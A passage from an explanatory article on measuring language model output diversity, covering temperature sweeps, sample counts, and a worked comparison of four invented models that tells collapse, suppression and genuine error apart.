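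These measures often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means identical wording and 1 means almost no overlap, scores for the open models ranged from 0.52 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.84 for Gemma 4 E4B, but the entropy score never exceeded 0.012. Omar and colleagues conclude that the sharpness of a model's distribution is largely separate from the stability of its output. This is plausible because entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not which answer is most likely. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 90% under one wording and "Canberra" 90% under another can have the same entropy both times.

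However, the size of the contrast depends partly on the scale. They divided the entropy changes by 10, so 0.012 represents a change of 0.12. That is about the entire entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 97.5% and 2.5%, which isn't negligible for a confident model. They also used only 16 prompts per dataset. The result is a good reason to report entropy alongside output stability, but it doesn't show that entropy hardly matters.

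### Sweeping the temperature

In a temperature sweep, the tester runs the same questions at several temperatures and records how accuracy and variety change. If variety hardly rises with temperature, the leading answer probably has nearly all the probability. For example, if a one-word answer has a probability of 99.9% and a single rival, raising the temperature to 2 only lowers it to about 97%. An answer that starts at 60% falls to 55% at the same temperature, so the rival appears almost half the time.

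D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, varied the temperature for three successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. They gave a small judge model a reference story and two candidates, and it chose the candidate with the more similar plot. Self-similarity is how often it chose a story by the model that wrote the reference. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 lowered self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% for the version with only supervised fine-tuning, but barely changed it for the versions after preference training and reinforcement learning.

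This is good evidence of concentration in the later versions, but the sweep stopped at a temperature of 1, so it doesn't show the effect of higher settings. A flat response also doesn't show whether the concentration is harmful, which depends on the task. It could also mean that an interface doesn't apply the temperature setting, which a tester can check by asking for a random number.

Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than unchanged variety, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 shifted the share of fully correct answers by at most 0.46 points in four models over 1,094 questions. Individual answers may have changed more.

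The opposite result, in which variety rises with temperature, needs careful interpretation because high temperatures also degrade the output of competent models. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 99% and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 1%, so that each has a probability of one in a million. Raising the temperature makes every unsuitable token more likely relative to the right one, and their combined probability soon exceeds that of the right token.

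| Temperature | Probability of the right token | Probability of 20 right tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 82% |
| 1.2 | 91% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 50% | about one in a million |
| 2 | 9% | practically zero |

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this trade-off for individual questions. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, using four models on tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Nearly every question had a single best temperature. On some questions, the model answered correctly at temperature zero and became less accurate as the temperature rose, while on others it answered incorrectly at zero, improved up to a certain temperature, and then declined.

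If a model fails a question at temperature zero but solves it at a moderate temperature, this suggests that the model could produce the right answer but ranked another higher. If it fails at every temperature, it may not have learned the answer, or the answer may be deeply suppressed. The best temperature varies by question, so testing only one higher setting can miss right answers that a sweep of temperatures would find.

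The number of problems a model solves also rises and then falls as temperature increases. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), four samples at a temperature of 0.85 solved 42 different problems. The number rose to 64 at 1.5 and fell to 34 at 2.5, where the outputs had degraded. A tester can find where this degradation begins by adding very easy questions to the sweep, because once the model starts to fail those, further variety is mostly noise.

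Matching a target amount of variety doesn't recover the original distribution either. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that OLMo's text became as varied as its training data only at a temperature of about 1.9. At that setting, more of the text fell outside the range of the real continuations, and an independent language model assigned it a lower probability than the training text.

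Simulated surveys have a similar limit. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), higher temperatures greatly reduced the collapse in two models simulating survey respondents but also produced more invalid replies, so the researchers chose a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise. Even at high temperatures, one of the models, Phi-3, gave overly uniform answers when its prompt described a person to imitate.

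### How many samples are enough

To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability p at least once, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

samples, which is roughly 3/p when p is small. An answer with a probability of 10% requires 29 samples, one with 1% requires 299, and one with 0.1% requires about 3,000.

Orly and colleagues work out what a given number of samples can measure. They define a question's hardness as the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of solving it, and show that K samples are most informative about questions whose hardness is close to K. By their calculation, 100 samples are useful mainly for questions with a success rate between about 0.2% and 3% per attempt. The model will almost always solve easier questions at least once in 100 attempts and usually fail harder ones every time, so the tester learns little from either group about how the sampling settings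 or training affected the model.

Drawing more samples per question does little to make an average accuracy more precise. In the earlier example with 75 easier and 125 harder questions, ten samples of each question give a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for one sample. A single sample on each of 2,000 questions gives 1.1 points for the same number of answers. A tester therefore needs many questions to measure averages, and also needs many samples per question to look for rare answers.

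Matthews and Hamilton (2026) show in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* how much variety a small sample can miss. They collected 1,130,888 poems from 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), about 70,000 from each. The prompts covered 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of rhymes, depending on the model. Yet every model rhymed thousands of different words, with totals ranging from 3,794 to 6,929.

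Someone who read a hundred of these poems would see the repetition but little of the wider vocabulary. A rhyme that occurs in one poem in 10,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 and a 99.9% chance of appearing in one of 70,000. Matthews and Hamilton, who initially doubted whether the models could rhyme at all, conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning that they can produce varied rhymes but mostly don't.

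Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of this variety came from the 248 subjects. The study doesn't show how varied a model's poems would be if it answered one prompt 70,000 times. It also didn't test the base models, so it can't show how much training narrowed the models' poetry. Matthews and Hamilton kept the sampling settings fixed and made no claim about quality. A few of the rare words were misspellings or formatting errors. The large vocabulary is still evidence that repetitive output doesn't imply a small repertoire.

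### Diagnosing four invented models

Suppose a tester gives four models 200 short-answer questions. Each question comes in five phrasings, plus an edited version that should have a different answer. The tester also draws 100 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and has access to a version of each model from before its last stage of training.

| Measure | Robust | Collapsed | Suppressed | Consistently mistaken |
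|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Same answer in every phrasing, solved questions | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Same answer in every phrasing, unsolved questions | 45% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Answer changes after the edit, solved questions | 96% | 15% | 96% | 96% |
| Answer changes after the edit, unsolved questions | 85% | 10% | 5% | 90% |
| Right answer in at least one of 100 samples, unsolved questions | 40% | 25% | 60% | 5% |
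| Earlier version right on the first attempt, unsolved questions | 10% | 45% | 90% | 5% |

An ordinary consistency score would rank the robust model last. That model gives the same answer to every phrasing for 92% of the 200 questions, compared with 96% for the other three models. The difference comes from the questions it gets wrong, where its answers vary because its confidence is low.

The collapsed model rarely changes its answer after an edit, even on questions it originally got right, so those right answers are not evidence of understanding. Its earlier version solved 45% of the questions it now misses, so the last stage of training probably caused much of the damage.

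The suppressed model responds normally to edits on the questions it solves but keeps giving one reply to the rest. If the unsolved questions all concern one topic, and the reply is a refusal or "I don't know", suppression is the likely cause. For 60% of the unsolved questions, the right answer appears at least once in 100 samples, and the earlier version of the model answered 90% of them correctly. Some of the right answers found by sampling could be lucky guesses, so the tester should check for this, as with leak@k.

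The consistently mistaken model changes its answers when the questions change, so it is responding to their content. It almost never produces the right answers to its unsolved questions, and its earlier version couldn't answer them either. If the earlier version also gave the same wrong answers, the errors probably predate the last stage of training.

The figures for unsolved questions are less precise than they look. Three of the models each have 120 unsolved questions, which gives a standard error of up to 4.6 points. The robust model has only 20, so its figure of 40% in the sampling row has a standard error of 11 points.

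### Cases that still look alike

The collapsed model in the table is easy to identify because it repeats its answer after edits. Collapse can also happen separately on each question. For example, training might turn a model that was divided between "Sydney" and "Canberra" into one that always answers "Sydney", without changing its answers about New Zealand. That model would respond to edits just as the mistaken model does, and if the right answers had become rare enough, the sampling results would match too. Only testing the earlier version would distinguish the two, because that version would sometimes answer "Canberra".

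Deep suppression and real ignorance can also look alike. If the suppressed model never produced the right answer in any sample, its outputs would match those of a model that had never learnt the topic and said so. Testing the earlier version could show that the model once had the knowledge, but not whether training had erased it or only hidden it. Investigating that would require a relearning test like the one suggested for unlearned models.

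Under Bajaj's distinction, an outside tester may have no signal that shows whether a model learned an error or collapsed on one question, while a developer who kept the earlier version of the model only needs to run the missing check. When the available tests can't separate two explanations, evaluators should report both.

### Testing through a restricted interface

Many outside testers can only send prompts and read replies. They can estimate the model's hidden probabilities by sampling repeatedly. Estimating the probability of an answer to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 samples of one prompt, and every phrasing and edit needs its own set of samples.

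Some interfaces also fix the temperature. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared models' ratings of emotions with people's, could run one reasoning model only at its default setting. A tester can still sample repeatedly at that setting and look for other answers by changing the prompt, for instance with Verbalized Sampling. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 produced about as much variety as reasoning in English at a temperature of 2. Changing the prompt or the reasoning language can uncover alternatives, but it doesn't measure how varied the answers to the original prompt are.

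The model behind an interface may also change during the test. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and that OpenAI supplies a system fingerprint to help users track this. They distinguish between getting identical text every time and getting each answer at about the same rate over time. The second is enough for these tests. A tester can mix original, rephrased and edited questions in the same session so that an update doesn't affect only one group.

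Saved replies can serve as a partial reference model. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of its outputs collapsed. A diversity measure detected the change two weekly checks before it showed in the accuracy figures. Comparing new replies with saved ones can reveal that a model's outputs have narrowed since the first test, but not whether they had already narrowed before it.

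Other checks require access to the model's parameters. Omar and colleagues couldn't measure internal activations in any of their three closed models, and could calculate entropy for only one. Removing the chat template or retraining a model to recover suppressed knowledge usually requires direct access too. Comparing stages of training requires earlier versions of the model, but a developer could let an outside tester query one through the same interface as the finished model without releasing it.
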